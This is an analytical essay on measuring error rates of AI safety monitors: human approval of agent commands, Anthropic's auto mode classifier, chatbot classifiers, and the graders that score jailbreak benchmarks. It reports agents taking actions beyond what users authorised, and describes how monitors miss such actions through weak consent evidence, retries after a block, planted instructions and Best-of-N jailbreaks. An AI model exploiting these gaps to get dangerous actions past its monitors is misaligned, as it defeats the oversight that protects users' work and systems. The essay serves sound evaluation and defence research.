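Airports already do something similar by projecting images of guns and bombs onto X-ray images of real passengers' bags, to keep screeners alert and measure their performance. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these fake threats. But professional screeners judged that 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The 88% hit rate may therefore overstate how well screeners would detect a real weapon, and it doesn't measure false alarms.

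Inserted cases don't always beat simpler methods. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, they improved sensitivity no more than having two people screen each case.

### Approval prompts

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts as a sign of *approval fatigue*, in which people stop reading prompts because there are too many. But if 1 in 1,000 prompts were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them.

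What users say and do provides better evidence of fatigue. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have written rules that approve some shell commands automatically. Most of these users have a rule so broad that it allows practically any command.

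Prompts can also be hard to judge, even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval played a part in 80, and uninformative prompts in 31. For instance, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the file contains. Such a prompt contains little evidence of danger, so it lowers *d'*, and telling reviewers to be more suspicious would mostly produce more false alarms.

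### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic needed to know which commands were dangerous to measure how often people catch them. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

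The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Anthropic's automatic check, which it calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and that testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
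| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both auto mode and a human reviewer to approve each command would have raised the hit rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that auto mode missed were also harder for people to spot.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline is consistent with both approval fatigue and the low-prevalence effect, though Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing of the dangerous commands at random. If it didn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start. Since testers approved about 83% of dangerous commands even early on, the decline explains only a small part of the overall miss rate.

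The rarity of danger is probably not the main explanation either. Volunteers in the visual-search experiments missed 30% to 40% of rare targets, while the testers missed 86%. The testers may not have understood the commands, or may not have cared what happened to code that wasn't theirs. Approving the deletion of every file in a disposable test environment is not obviously wrong. Developers might be more careful with their own work, or less careful because nobody is evaluating them.

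Anthropic also sells the product that contains the automatic check, so it has an interest in the result. The outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, which makes the basic counts more credible, but an independent replication would be useful.

### The missing false-alarm rates

Anthropic published no false-alarm rate for the testers or for auto mode on the harmless prompts in the same sessions. Without those rates, the hit rates of 13.6% and 89% are compatible with many values of *d'*:

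| If the false-alarm rate were | d' of testers | d' of auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 4.3 |
| 1% | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| 3% | 0.8 | 3.1 |
| 20% | −0.3 | 2.1 |

Auto mode is probably better than the testers at telling dangerous commands from harmless ones, but the experiment doesn't establish by how much, because their false-alarm rates may differ. If testers rejected 0.1% of harmless commands and auto mode blocked 20%, the two would be about equally good at telling commands apart, and auto mode would only have a much lower threshold for blocking. That combination is unlikely, since only about 10% of sessions include a block at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode.

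The 3% of prompts that real users reject can't stand in for the testers' missing false-alarm rate. If danger is rare, nearly all of those rejections must be of harmless commands, so 3% may be close to a false-alarm rate for real users. But real users know their own code and may reject a harmless command because they want the job done another way. They also see different prompts, because their own rules have already approved many routine commands and some users have turned prompts off altogether. Combining the 3% with the testers' 13.6% would give a *d'* of 0.8 that describes neither group.

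The better solution is to measure both false-alarm rates on the ordinary prompts that testers answered before they reached the dangerous one. The share they rejected would be their false-alarm rate, and running auto mode on the same prompts would give the rate for auto mode.

### An experiment that measured both errors

Yan (2026) counted both false alarms and misses in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

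The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the excessive actions and 5.9% of the necessary ones, which implies a *d'* of about 1.8. They did much better than Anthropic's testers, but they reviewed only 18 actions, 39% of which were excessive, and the descriptions were in plain language. Which actions counted as excessive was also debatable. Most participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which counted as a miss because nobody had asked for it. Excluding that action, they blocked 68% of the excessive ones.

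Fewer prompts did not make people more careful. For another 44 participants, a model automatically approved eight of the necessary actions, leaving ten prompts, seven of them for excessive actions. These participants blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions, no more than the first group. A third group of 35 set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They saw 11 prompts on average but blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, mainly because they had usually chosen "ask me" and then approved the action when prompted.

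These results suggest that raising the share of dangerous prompts may not sharpen reviewers' attention. Ten prompts may be too few for people to notice that most are excessive, whereas volunteers in visual-search experiments see hundreds of images.

### Testing reviewers under working conditions

Error rates from a test set that is half dangerous may hold for a detector with a fixed threshold, but they can mislead an evaluator about people, whose thresholds may move when danger becomes rare. In the study by Evans and colleagues, radiologists missed 12% of cancers in the laboratory session and 30% in the clinic. Their false alarm rate was 27% in the laboratory and 20% in the clinic, though that difference may not be real. A hospital that tested its radiologists only in the laboratory would therefore expect too few misses and perhaps too many false alarms.

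Evaluators can estimate how reviewers perform at work by hiding a few known dangerous cases among the normal ones, as Evans and colleagues did. This is slow if each reviewer has to see many dangerous cases. Anthropic's design avoids this by giving many people one dangerous command each, which keeps danger rare for everyone and still yields a precise hit rate for the group. One command per person is too few to identify which individuals are careless.

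## Error rates measured on deployed safety systems

Anthropic has published the false alarm and miss rates for auto mode, Claude Code's automatic check. Outside researchers have also tested it on harder cases, so it is unusually well documented for a safety system in daily use.

### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, the assistant can read and search files without review. It can also edit files in the project folder without review, because users can inspect and undo those edits. A classifier reviews most other actions, such as shell commands and network requests. According to Anthropic, the classifier is a language model that sees only the user's messages and the assistant's actions. Anthropic withholds the assistant's explanations, which might persuade the classifier to allow something dangerous, and the results of earlier actions, which might contain an attacker's instructions.

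Anthropic tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on a set of real dangerous actions when it was also given the explanations and results. When given only the actions, it missed the fewest dangerous ones but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier has two stages, a quick one and a more careful one that rechecks whatever the first flags. Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions:

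| | False alarms, 10,000 real actions | Misses, 52 real dangerous actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage can only clear actions that the first has flagged, so it can reduce false alarms but not misses. It still makes the system better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones. On the real actions, *d'* is about 2.9 for the first stage alone and 3.6 for both together. If Anthropic had reduced false alarms to 0.4% by raising the first stage's threshold alone, the standard theory predicts that it would have missed about 41% of the dangerous actions.

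### How far to trust the 17%

The 17% miss rate is based on nine misses in 52 actions, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 9% to 30%. The false-alarm rate is much more precise, at about 0.3% to 0.5%, because it comes from 10,000 actions.

The interval accounts only for chance, not for bias in how Anthropic collected the 52 actions. They come from sessions in which an employee rejected the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for the classifier to detect. Anthropic also used this set to tune the first stage and to choose what input the classifier receives, so the results could be better than they would be on new actions.

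Anthropic measured the false-alarm rate on its own employees' work, which may differ from that of other users. It does not say how it checked that the blocked actions were harmless, or whether the 10,000 actions include file reads and edits that skip the classifier. If they do, the false-alarm rate among the actions the classifier reviews is higher than 0.4%.

Anthropic calls 17% "the honest number" and says that whether it is acceptable depends on the alternative. Auto mode is much safer than running with no checks, but someone who carefully reviews every action might do better without it. (Few of the 1,053 paid testers in Anthropic's later experiment were that careful.)

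### How many blocks are right?

Precision depends on how often the assistant attempts something dangerous, and Anthropic has not published that figure. The table shows what the two published rates imply for a million reviewed actions at three assumed prevalences:

| Assumed prevalence | Dangerous actions blocked | Dangerous actions allowed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8,300 | 1,700 | 3,960 | 68% |
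| 1 in 1,000 | 830 | 170 | 3,996 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2% |

The small sample of dangerous actions leaves the miss rate uncertain, but this hardly affects precision. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, a miss rate between 9% and 30% gives a precision of 15% to 19%. The uncertainty has a much larger effect on the number of dangerous actions the system allows, which could be from about 90 to 300 of every 1,000 dangerous actions.

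Customer records don't show how many blocks are correct. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) presents the roughly 10% of sessions with a block at Gusto as evidence that the classifier is useful. But if each harmless action has a 0.4% chance of a false alarm, a session with 26 reviewed actions has a 10% chance of at least one. False alarms alone could produce the same figure, even if the assistant never attempted anything dangerous. One Gusto engineer said the blocks he encountered made sense, which is better evidence but covers only his own sessions.

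Anthropic also looked for serious harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. A model graded how severe any harm was and whether the user had explicitly asked for the action. Anthropic reports that 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested.

This comparison favours auto mode, but neither figure is a miss rate, because the denominator is flagged sessions, not dangerous actions. Users also chose their own mode. Those who approved actions by hand may have been doing riskier work, so the classifier may not account for all of the difference.

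### A test with ambiguous requests

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on requests that leave some doubt about what the user has authorised. They wrote 128 prompts about four routine tasks: deleting old code branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and deleting stored files. In one prompt, the user remarks that a stale job "could use attention". The cluster also contains similar jobs that the assistant must leave alone.

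The assistant attempted 253 actions that would change something. Claude Opus judged whether each one stayed within what the user had authorised, and a person who checked 50 of these judgements agreed with 44. These are the results:

| Actions | Dangerous, blocked | Dangerous, allowed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, allowed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 81.0% | 19.8% |
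| 160 that the classifier reviewed | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| 93 file edits that it did not review | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 | 100% | 0% |

Auto mode blocked 19.0% of the dangerous actions and 19.8% of the harmless ones, so its *d'* was about zero, which neither rate shows alone. On these tasks, a lower threshold would probably have stopped harmless actions about as often as dangerous ones, but a reader who saw only the 81.0% miss rate might conclude that the threshold was too high.

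Unreviewed file edits explain only part of the errors, because the classifier blocked 29.7% of the dangerous actions it did review and 31.9% of the harmless ones. For job cancellation, auto mode blocked 47% of dangerous actions and 11% of harmless ones, but about 40 of the 57 harmless actions were file edits, which it always allows. Without the edits, the classifier blocked 15 of 30 dangerous actions and 6 of 17 harmless ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

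The classifier blocked more actions when the stakes were higher, but it showed no sign of being better at telling dangerous actions from safe ones. On tasks involving production systems or other high-impact targets, auto mode blocked 25% of dangerous actions, up from 12% on the low-impact versions of the same tasks. Its false-alarm rate rose from 9% to 35%.

Some of the false alarms are not independent. When the classifier blocked a command to restart several services, the assistant often tried restarting them one at a time, and each further block counted as another false alarm. Ji and colleagues accounted for this kind of clustering in their confidence interval of 73.8% to 87.4% for the miss rate.

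### Why both results can be right

Anthropic measured false alarms on ordinary work, most of which is easy to recognise as harmless. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so nearly all their harmless actions are hard negatives. If hard negatives cause false alarms at the rate Ji and colleagues found, they can make up at most about 2% of Anthropic's 10,000 actions, since that many would produce all 40 of its false alarms.

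The results also point to the same weakness in the classifier. Anthropic examined the misses and found that the classifier had usually recognised the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. Ji and colleagues built their whole test from cases where consent is similarly in doubt.

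The classifier's input may not contain enough information to judge some of these cases. A command to cancel a particular job looks the same whether the job belongs to the user or to a colleague, and the input doesn't include the query that would show the owner. Anthropic accepts this limitation because restricting the input also protects the classifier from planted instructions.

Which result is more relevant to an operator therefore depends on which test is closer to their own work. Anthropic's false-alarm rate is probably the better guide for a programmer who mostly runs tests and installs packages. A team that uses the assistant to clean up shared servers should worry more about the results from Ji and colleagues.

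### What has changed since April

Anthropic has revised auto mode considerably since then. The classifier originally ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and its default model is now Sonnet 5. Anthropic's current documentation lists many more actions that the classifier blocks by default, including commands that affect more of a shared cluster than the user named, and deleting certain things that the assistant did not create and the user did not name. When a command could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

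These rules cover some of the situations that Ji and colleagues tested, so a repeat of their experiment might go better. But the assistant can still edit most files in the project folder without review, so the 51 dangerous edits in their test would probably still go through.

Anthropic made another change after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks inserted into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that this is not the miss rate on real traffic, and it does not report false-alarm rates from before and after the change. The fall in misses therefore does not establish that the classifier became better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. Moving the threshold alone could have produced the same fall, but would have raised a false-alarm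 rate of 0.4% to about 0.9%.

In the new version, Anthropic's servers do much of the reviewing, and Claude Code blocks an action as a precaution if they return no verdict. A faulty connection can therefore cause false alarms that a test of the classifier would not count.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a more recent version of auto mode on commands whose text doesn't show their effects. In each of 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the assistant to run a tool that also deletes or overwrites a file it should leave alone. Each task has a twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. With auto mode, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when a similar assistant ran with no approval step. That difference of nine tasks could be due to chance. Auto mode blocked 3.9% of the harmless twins.

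Wu and colleagues ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so these are not the error rates of the product that Anthropic's customers use. The experiment is more useful for learning what a classifier needs to see. They built an alternative that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the project and shows the classifier what changed. When this replaced the built-in check in Claude Code, it reduced harm to 6.9% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 2.0% of the harmless twins. A stricter threshold could not have improved both figures, because it would not have reduced the number of harmless tasks blocked.

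### When a false alarm costs only a retry

In auto mode, a false alarm usually leads only to a retry. If every false alarm ended the session, a rate of 0.4% would be a serious nuisance, since a long task can involve hundreds of actions. The less disruption each false alarm causes, the more of them are worth accepting to prevent one miss.

Suppose that 1 reviewed action in 1,000 is dangerous. At the published rates, the first stage alone would catch about 104 more dangerous actions per million reviewed than both stages together, but it would raise about 81,000 more false alarms, or roughly 780 for each extra catch. If each false alarm requires a ten-second retry, 780 of them take about two hours. If each requires five minutes of a person's time, they take 65 hours.

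A miss that destroys a day's work is worse than two hours of retries but not as bad as 65 hours of interruptions. By this calculation, a false-alarm rate of 8.5% could be acceptable if the assistant handles the alarms itself, but 0.4% would be better if a person has to handle them.

However, false alarms cause little disruption only while they are fairly rare, because repeated blocks make auto mode go back to asking the user. On average, a session would reach the limit of twenty blocks after about 5,000 reviewed actions at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, and after about 235 at 8.5%. From then on, some false alarms take up a person's time again, and the calculation above no longer holds.

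Anthropic has also changed what happens when an unattended session reaches the limit. At first, the session stopped. According to the current documentation, the blocked action does not run but the assistant keeps working. A false alarm therefore disrupts less work, without any change to the classifier.

Retrying after a block doesn't always work. OpenAI has a similar system, Auto-review, in its programming assistant Codex. OpenAI reports that Codex finds an acceptable solution after a block in more than half of cases. Some of the remaining blocks may have been correct and left no acceptable way to do the task, but others may have been false alarms that left the user without a result.

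Retries can also increase misses, as an attacker's repeated attempts can. At a miss rate of 17%, at least one of three attempts at the same dangerous action would get through 43% of the time if the attempts were independent. Anthropic tells the assistant to look for a safer way instead of working around the block, and the limits on repeated blocks are a further safeguard. Raising those limits would make false alarms less disruptive, but it would also give an assistant that keeps trying more chances to get a dangerous action through.

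### Flag rates on live traffic

False alarms are easier to measure on live traffic than misses, because finding them only requires examining the cases that the system stopped. If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, someone would have to label about 52,000 randomly chosen actions to find 52 dangerous ones. Many companies skip the labels and publish the *flag rate*, the share of all traffic that the system stops, rightly or wrongly.

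When danger is rare, the flag rate is close to the false-alarm rate or somewhat above it. For example, OpenAI says that Auto-review approves around 99% of the actions it reviews, so its false-alarm rate on those actions is at most about 1%. This isn't directly comparable to auto mode's 0.4%, because Codex runs most actions without approval in a restricted environment, and Auto-review checks only the small fraction that need permission.

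Anthropic's constitutional classifiers screen conversations with its chatbots for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are named for the written rules, or constitution, that the company uses to generate their training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an early version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 conversations from real traffic.

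*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a flag rate of only 0.05% for a newer version. The rate was measured from December 2025 to January 2026 in a *shadow deployment*, in which a classifier scores real traffic without affecting the answers users receive. Like auto mode, this version has a first stage that uses little compute and a more thorough second stage. The first stage passed about 5.5% of the traffic to the second, which flagged less than 1% of what it received.

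The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% probably exaggerates the improvement, because the older figure counts conversations and the newer one counts queries. A conversation with several queries has several chances to trigger an alarm. Cunningham and colleagues also list a flag rate of 0.073% for their own implementation of the older design, and the new system stops about a third fewer queries than that implementation.

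They also report that the new system is harder to defeat. Paid testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to reveal about four weaknesses, and would reveal one or none roughly 12% of the time, so the evidence for an improvement is suggestive but not strong. These results also don't provide a miss rate, because the testers were searching for weaknesses rather than sending a fixed set of dangerous requests.

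A flag rate also limits precision, the share of flags that are correct. The system can't catch more dangerous queries than there are, so its precision is at most the prevalence of dangerous queries divided by the flag rate. If 1 query in 100,000 were dangerous, at most 2% of the flags could be correct at a flag rate of 0.05%. That might still be acceptable for a system that detects queries about weapons that could kill thousands of people, especially since it would flag only 1 query in 2,000.

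Some figures for live systems give only a relative change, without the underlying error rates. In August 2026, Anthropic retrained Claude Fable 5's biology classifier, which now diverts questions to a weaker model about 85% less often. The company verified that the classifier still "generally" responds to harmful and dual-use research questions, but gives no miss rate. Raising the classifier's threshold could also have reduced flags by 85%, so outside readers cannot verify Anthropic's claim that the classifier got better at distinguishing questions it should flag from those it shouldn't.

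Anthropic reports that an earlier update to Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier blocks one method of getting around the safeguards in over 99% of cases. The update also raised false alarms on coding requests, but Anthropic gives no figure for the increase.

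## Errors made by the graders that score safety tests

To calculate a model's error rates, an evaluator has to label every response as a refusal, a harmless answer, or a harmful answer. Large tests produce too many responses for people to read, so most evaluators use a language model or a trained classifier as the grader. The grader's own misses and false alarms can distort either of the model's error rates.

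### The MLCommons grader

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* sends harmful prompts to eight open models, first as written and then disguised with jailbreak techniques. Its grader is an ensemble of language models that checks for refusals, decodes responses written in a cipher, and scores the rest on two scales from 0 to 2. One scale measures whether the response treats the harmful behaviour as acceptable, and the other whether it gives information that would help someone do it. For most kinds of harm, a response that scores 2 on either scale counts as unsafe.

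The developers compared the grader's labels with human labels on 859 responses. The grader missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones, which gives a *d'* of about 1.3 and a *c* of −0.3. The developers kept misses low because they consider them the more serious error, and they found no better balance among the ensembles they tried.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses (2%) are unsafe. The grader would flag about 17 of those 20, but also about 371 of the 980 safe ones, so it would report an unsafe rate of 38.8%. This is another case of the base-rate fallacy. If another model gave unsafe responses 20% of the time, ten times as often, the grader would report 47.0%, only about eight points higher.

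The developers warn against treating the absolute rates as precise and put more trust in relative grades. They divide each model's reported unsafe rate by that of a reference model, which they expect to cancel part of the error that all models share. They add that some of the error may vary between models and attacks and therefore not cancel.

If the grader's error rates are the same for every model, its scores should put the models in the right order. But dividing one model's reported rate by another's does not remove the false alarms. In the example, the true ratio is 10 but the reported ratio is 1.2. The benchmark grades a model "Poor" at a ratio of 3 or more and "Good" between 0.5 and 1.5, so the more dangerous model would be graded "Good" instead of "Poor". Subtracting one reported rate from the other cancels the shared false alarms, but the reported difference is only 46% of the true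 difference.

### Recovering the true rate

An evaluator who knows the grader's error rates can work backwards. If u is the true share of unsafe responses, H is the grader's hit rate and FA is its false-alarm rate, then

reported rate = u × H + (1 − u) × FA

Solving for u gives

u = (reported rate − FA) ÷ (H − FA)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. In the example, (0.388 − 0.379) ÷ (0.836 − 0.379) recovers the true 2%.

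That estimate depends on a difference of less than one percentage point between two large numbers. If the grader's false-alarm rate were 36%, the same grader results would mean that 5.9% of responses were unsafe. If it were 40%, the estimate would be −2.7%, which is impossible.

The benchmark's grader flagged 11.08% of responses to the original prompts and 18.65% of responses to the disguised ones. At the error rates measured on the 859 labelled responses, it would flag about 37.9% even if every response were safe. Correcting for those errors therefore gives impossible unsafe-response rates of −59% and −42%, so the error rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole. The labelled responses came from only 15 prompts and a different set of models, and they may have included fewer plain refusals, which are easy to grade.

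Some researchers replace negative results with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does in a study of scientific peer review. Doing that here would give all eight models a perfect average score and hide the mismatch.

The benchmark's main result, a rise of 7.57 points under attack, is also uncertain. The developers say that jailbreaks produce responses that are much harder to grade. If the grader raises more false alarms on these responses, some of the rise is not real. The grader might also miss more unsafe responses because it fails to decode them. The developers suggest this as one explanation for why three models seemed safer under attack.

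A grader that misses most problems may flag nothing at all, and correcting for its misses by scaling up zero flags still gives zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a grader with a hit rate of roughly 20% flagged nothing in a batch of conversations from a commercial AI agent. If 5 of 100 responses were bad, a grader with that hit rate would miss all five about a third of the time.

The main results of *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether agents stay within their permitted limits, are the uncorrected rate and a lower bound based on violations that software can verify. The paper uses the corrected rate only to check how much grader error might matter.

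### How many human labels a correction needs

Lee and colleagues also provide a confidence interval that accounts for sampling error in both the test and the human-labelled sample. The table applies the large-sample version of their formula to the earlier example, in which 2% of responses are unsafe. It assumes that the grader labels 3,000 responses and that people have labelled another 800, half of them safe and half unsafe, to measure the grader's errors.

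| Grader | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Reported unsafe rate | 95% margin after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | 16% | 38% | 39% | ±11 points |
| JailbreakBench | 25% | 12% | 13% | ±5 points |
| JADES | 8% | 4% | 6% | ±2 points |

The error rates in the last two rows follow from results in Mu (2026), *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*. Mu tested six graders on the same two sets of human-labelled responses, and JADES did best on both. JADES splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the response answers each, while JailbreakBench's grader gives one overall verdict. The rates in these two rows are for 330 responses, none of them refusals. MLCommons tested its grader on different responses, so its error rates aren't directly comparable with those of the other two.

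In this example, correcting even JADES would be a poor use of the human labels. If people labelled 800 randomly chosen test responses and the evaluator ignored the grader, the margin would be about ±1 point. Lee and colleagues show that a corrected grader beats human labels alone only when the grader is accurate and the true rate is not too close to 0% or 100%. None of the seven model graders they examined met this condition on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier task.

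Grading more responses would hardly reduce the MLCommons grader's margin of error. Even with an unlimited number, the margin would still be about ±10 points, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the grader's false-alarm rate. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend a small pilot to find out which kind of response needs more labels. In this case, using almost all 800 labels on safe responses would reduce the margin to about ±8 points.

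Another method, *prediction-powered inference*, takes the grader's reported rate and subtracts its average error on a random sample that people have also labelled. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this method gives narrower intervals than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. With 800 human labels, the margin of error for the MLCommons grader would be about ±4 points. A refinement called PPI++ gives less weight to an uninformative grader. Here it would give the grader almost no weight and reduce the margin to about ±1 point, the same as with human labels alone.

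Prediction-powered inference requires the human-labelled sample to resemble the test responses. If half the labelled responses are unsafe but only 2% of the test responses are, its estimate will be biased. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this bias if the grader's false-alarm and miss rates are the same in both sets of responses.

### When the grader's errors differ between models

That condition often fails when an evaluator compares models. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe two example systems that each give unsafe responses half the time. The grader is 80% accurate on both, yet it reports an unsafe rate of 46% for one and 60% for the other.

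The reported rates imply that the grader catches 76% of the first system's unsafe responses and flags 16% of its safe ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Each system needs to be corrected with its own error rates, because correcting both with the average makes the estimates less accurate, changing them to 38% and 62%.

Real graders behave differently from one model to another. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two graders often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful response, an error that was rare with other models. They recommend publishing the grader's error rates separately for each system and each attack.

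*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that applying the same correction for grader error to two models can fail badly. Its example uses biology questions with known answers, not a safety test. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. The shared correction widened that gap to 33 points, with a confidence interval far from zero. The grader was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers, where its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate (H − FA) was 0.09, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

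Separate corrections removed the false confidence, but their interval of −64 to +53 points was too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, though it estimated the lead at 14.9 points.

Fiedler recommends publishing H − FA for each model, along with H and FA themselves. The separate rates are essential because an evaluator who compared only H − FA would find no sign of a problem in the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, where it is 0.6 for both systems.

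False alarms can also distort comparisons between attacks. An attack called Best-of-N tries up to 10,000 variations of a prompt, and evaluators usually count it as successful if the grader flags any response. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, 100 harmless responses would produce at least one false alarm 63% of the time, if the errors were independent. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Best-of-N went from the most successful attack to the least successful once the researchers allowed for false alarms.

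The "coin flip" in that title describes how graders performed on a selected set of responses. The researchers collected 6,642 human labels and found that four graders were often close to chance, but they labelled only responses that a fifth grader had already flagged, which excludes most of the easy cases. The graders would probably do much better on a full set of responses. Still, people judged only 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful, so more than three-quarters of the fifth grader's alarms were false.

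### Agreement about refusals but not about harm

Al Hasan and Biswas audited 21 open models, using two graders, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, to label each response as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer. The correlation between the two graders' figures was 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. Most disagreements were about responses with partial disclaimers, indirect help or a safety warning followed by an answer.

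A refusal is usually obvious from its wording, but deciding whether an answer is harmful requires judging how much help is too much. Part of the difference may also be statistical, because many of the models almost never gave unsafe answers, and small disagreements lower a correlation more when the models differ little.

One of a model's two error rates can therefore be much more certain than the other. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B refused just under 9% of the harmless prompts according to both graders, but its rate of harmful compliance was 0.11% according to one and 1.12% according to the other. Its *d'* is 4.4 with the first grader and 3.6 with the second, although the responses are the same. In an expected-cost calculation, the harm from misses would be ten times as large with the second grader.

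Noisy miss rates also make it harder to tell whether over-refusal and harmful compliance are related, because random error pulls a correlation towards zero. If agreement between graders is used to measure reliability, a true correlation of −0.5 would appear as about −0.3. This effect can't explain the near-zero correlation in the full audit, but the correlation of −0.38 without the outlier Airavata could reflect a true correlation of about −0.64.

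One of the two researchers also examined 50 of the disagreements by hand and sided with the Llama grader in 47 and the Qwen grader in 41. These counts add up to more than 50, so the researcher can't have required exact matches in cases where the graders gave different labels. The researcher may have counted refusals and safe answers as the same label. Agreement between graders would not prove them right, since *A Coin Flip for Safety* found prompts on which the graders were nearly unanimous but people disagreed with them.

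### When people disagree

All these corrections treat human labels as the truth, but people disagree, especially about borderline cases. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark in several languages, ten people judged each item in a sample. Individual judgements matched the benchmark's labels 81.6% of the time overall, but only 72.6% of the time for responses written to fall near the boundary of a safety rule. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), people labelled prompts that a strong guard had misclassified, and their agreement was 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

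Harm can be easier to judge than helpfulness. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), people who scored the same agent sessions gave identical scores for the risk of the agent's tool calls 91.5% of the time, but for the agent's helpfulness 49.6% of the time. The effect of a tool call may be easier to see than the harm in a piece of text. Agreement on risk would also be high if nearly all the calls were plainly harmless.

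MLCommons had nine people label the same 40 responses. Inter-rater reliability was 0.88 for the final verdict, but 0.54 and 0.63 for the two scales it was based on. One person labelled the remaining responses alone, so it is unknown how often a second person would have disagreed.

When unsafe responses are rare, even a few wrong human labels can make a good grader seem to miss many of them. Suppose that people mislabel 5% of safe responses and 5% of unsafe ones. If half the responses are unsafe, a perfect grader will seem to miss 5% of them. If only 2% are unsafe, it will seem to miss 72%, because most of the responses that people labelled unsafe are really safe. A majority vote of three people with independent errors would reduce that 72% to about 26%.

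Collecting more votes on each response helps with careless mistakes, but not with disagreements about what the rule should be. When people disagree about the rule, an evaluator can calculate the result twice, counting the disputed responses first as safe and then as unsafe. If 2% of a model's answers to dangerous requests are clearly harmful and another 3% are disputed, its miss rate is between 2% and 5%.

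## What share of dangerous cases a test set should contain

People who build a test set can copy the mix of dangerous and harmless cases found in real use, include equal numbers of each, or add extra dangerous and borderline cases and correct for them afterwards. With any of these mixes, they can also report results for several assumed shares of dangerous cases.

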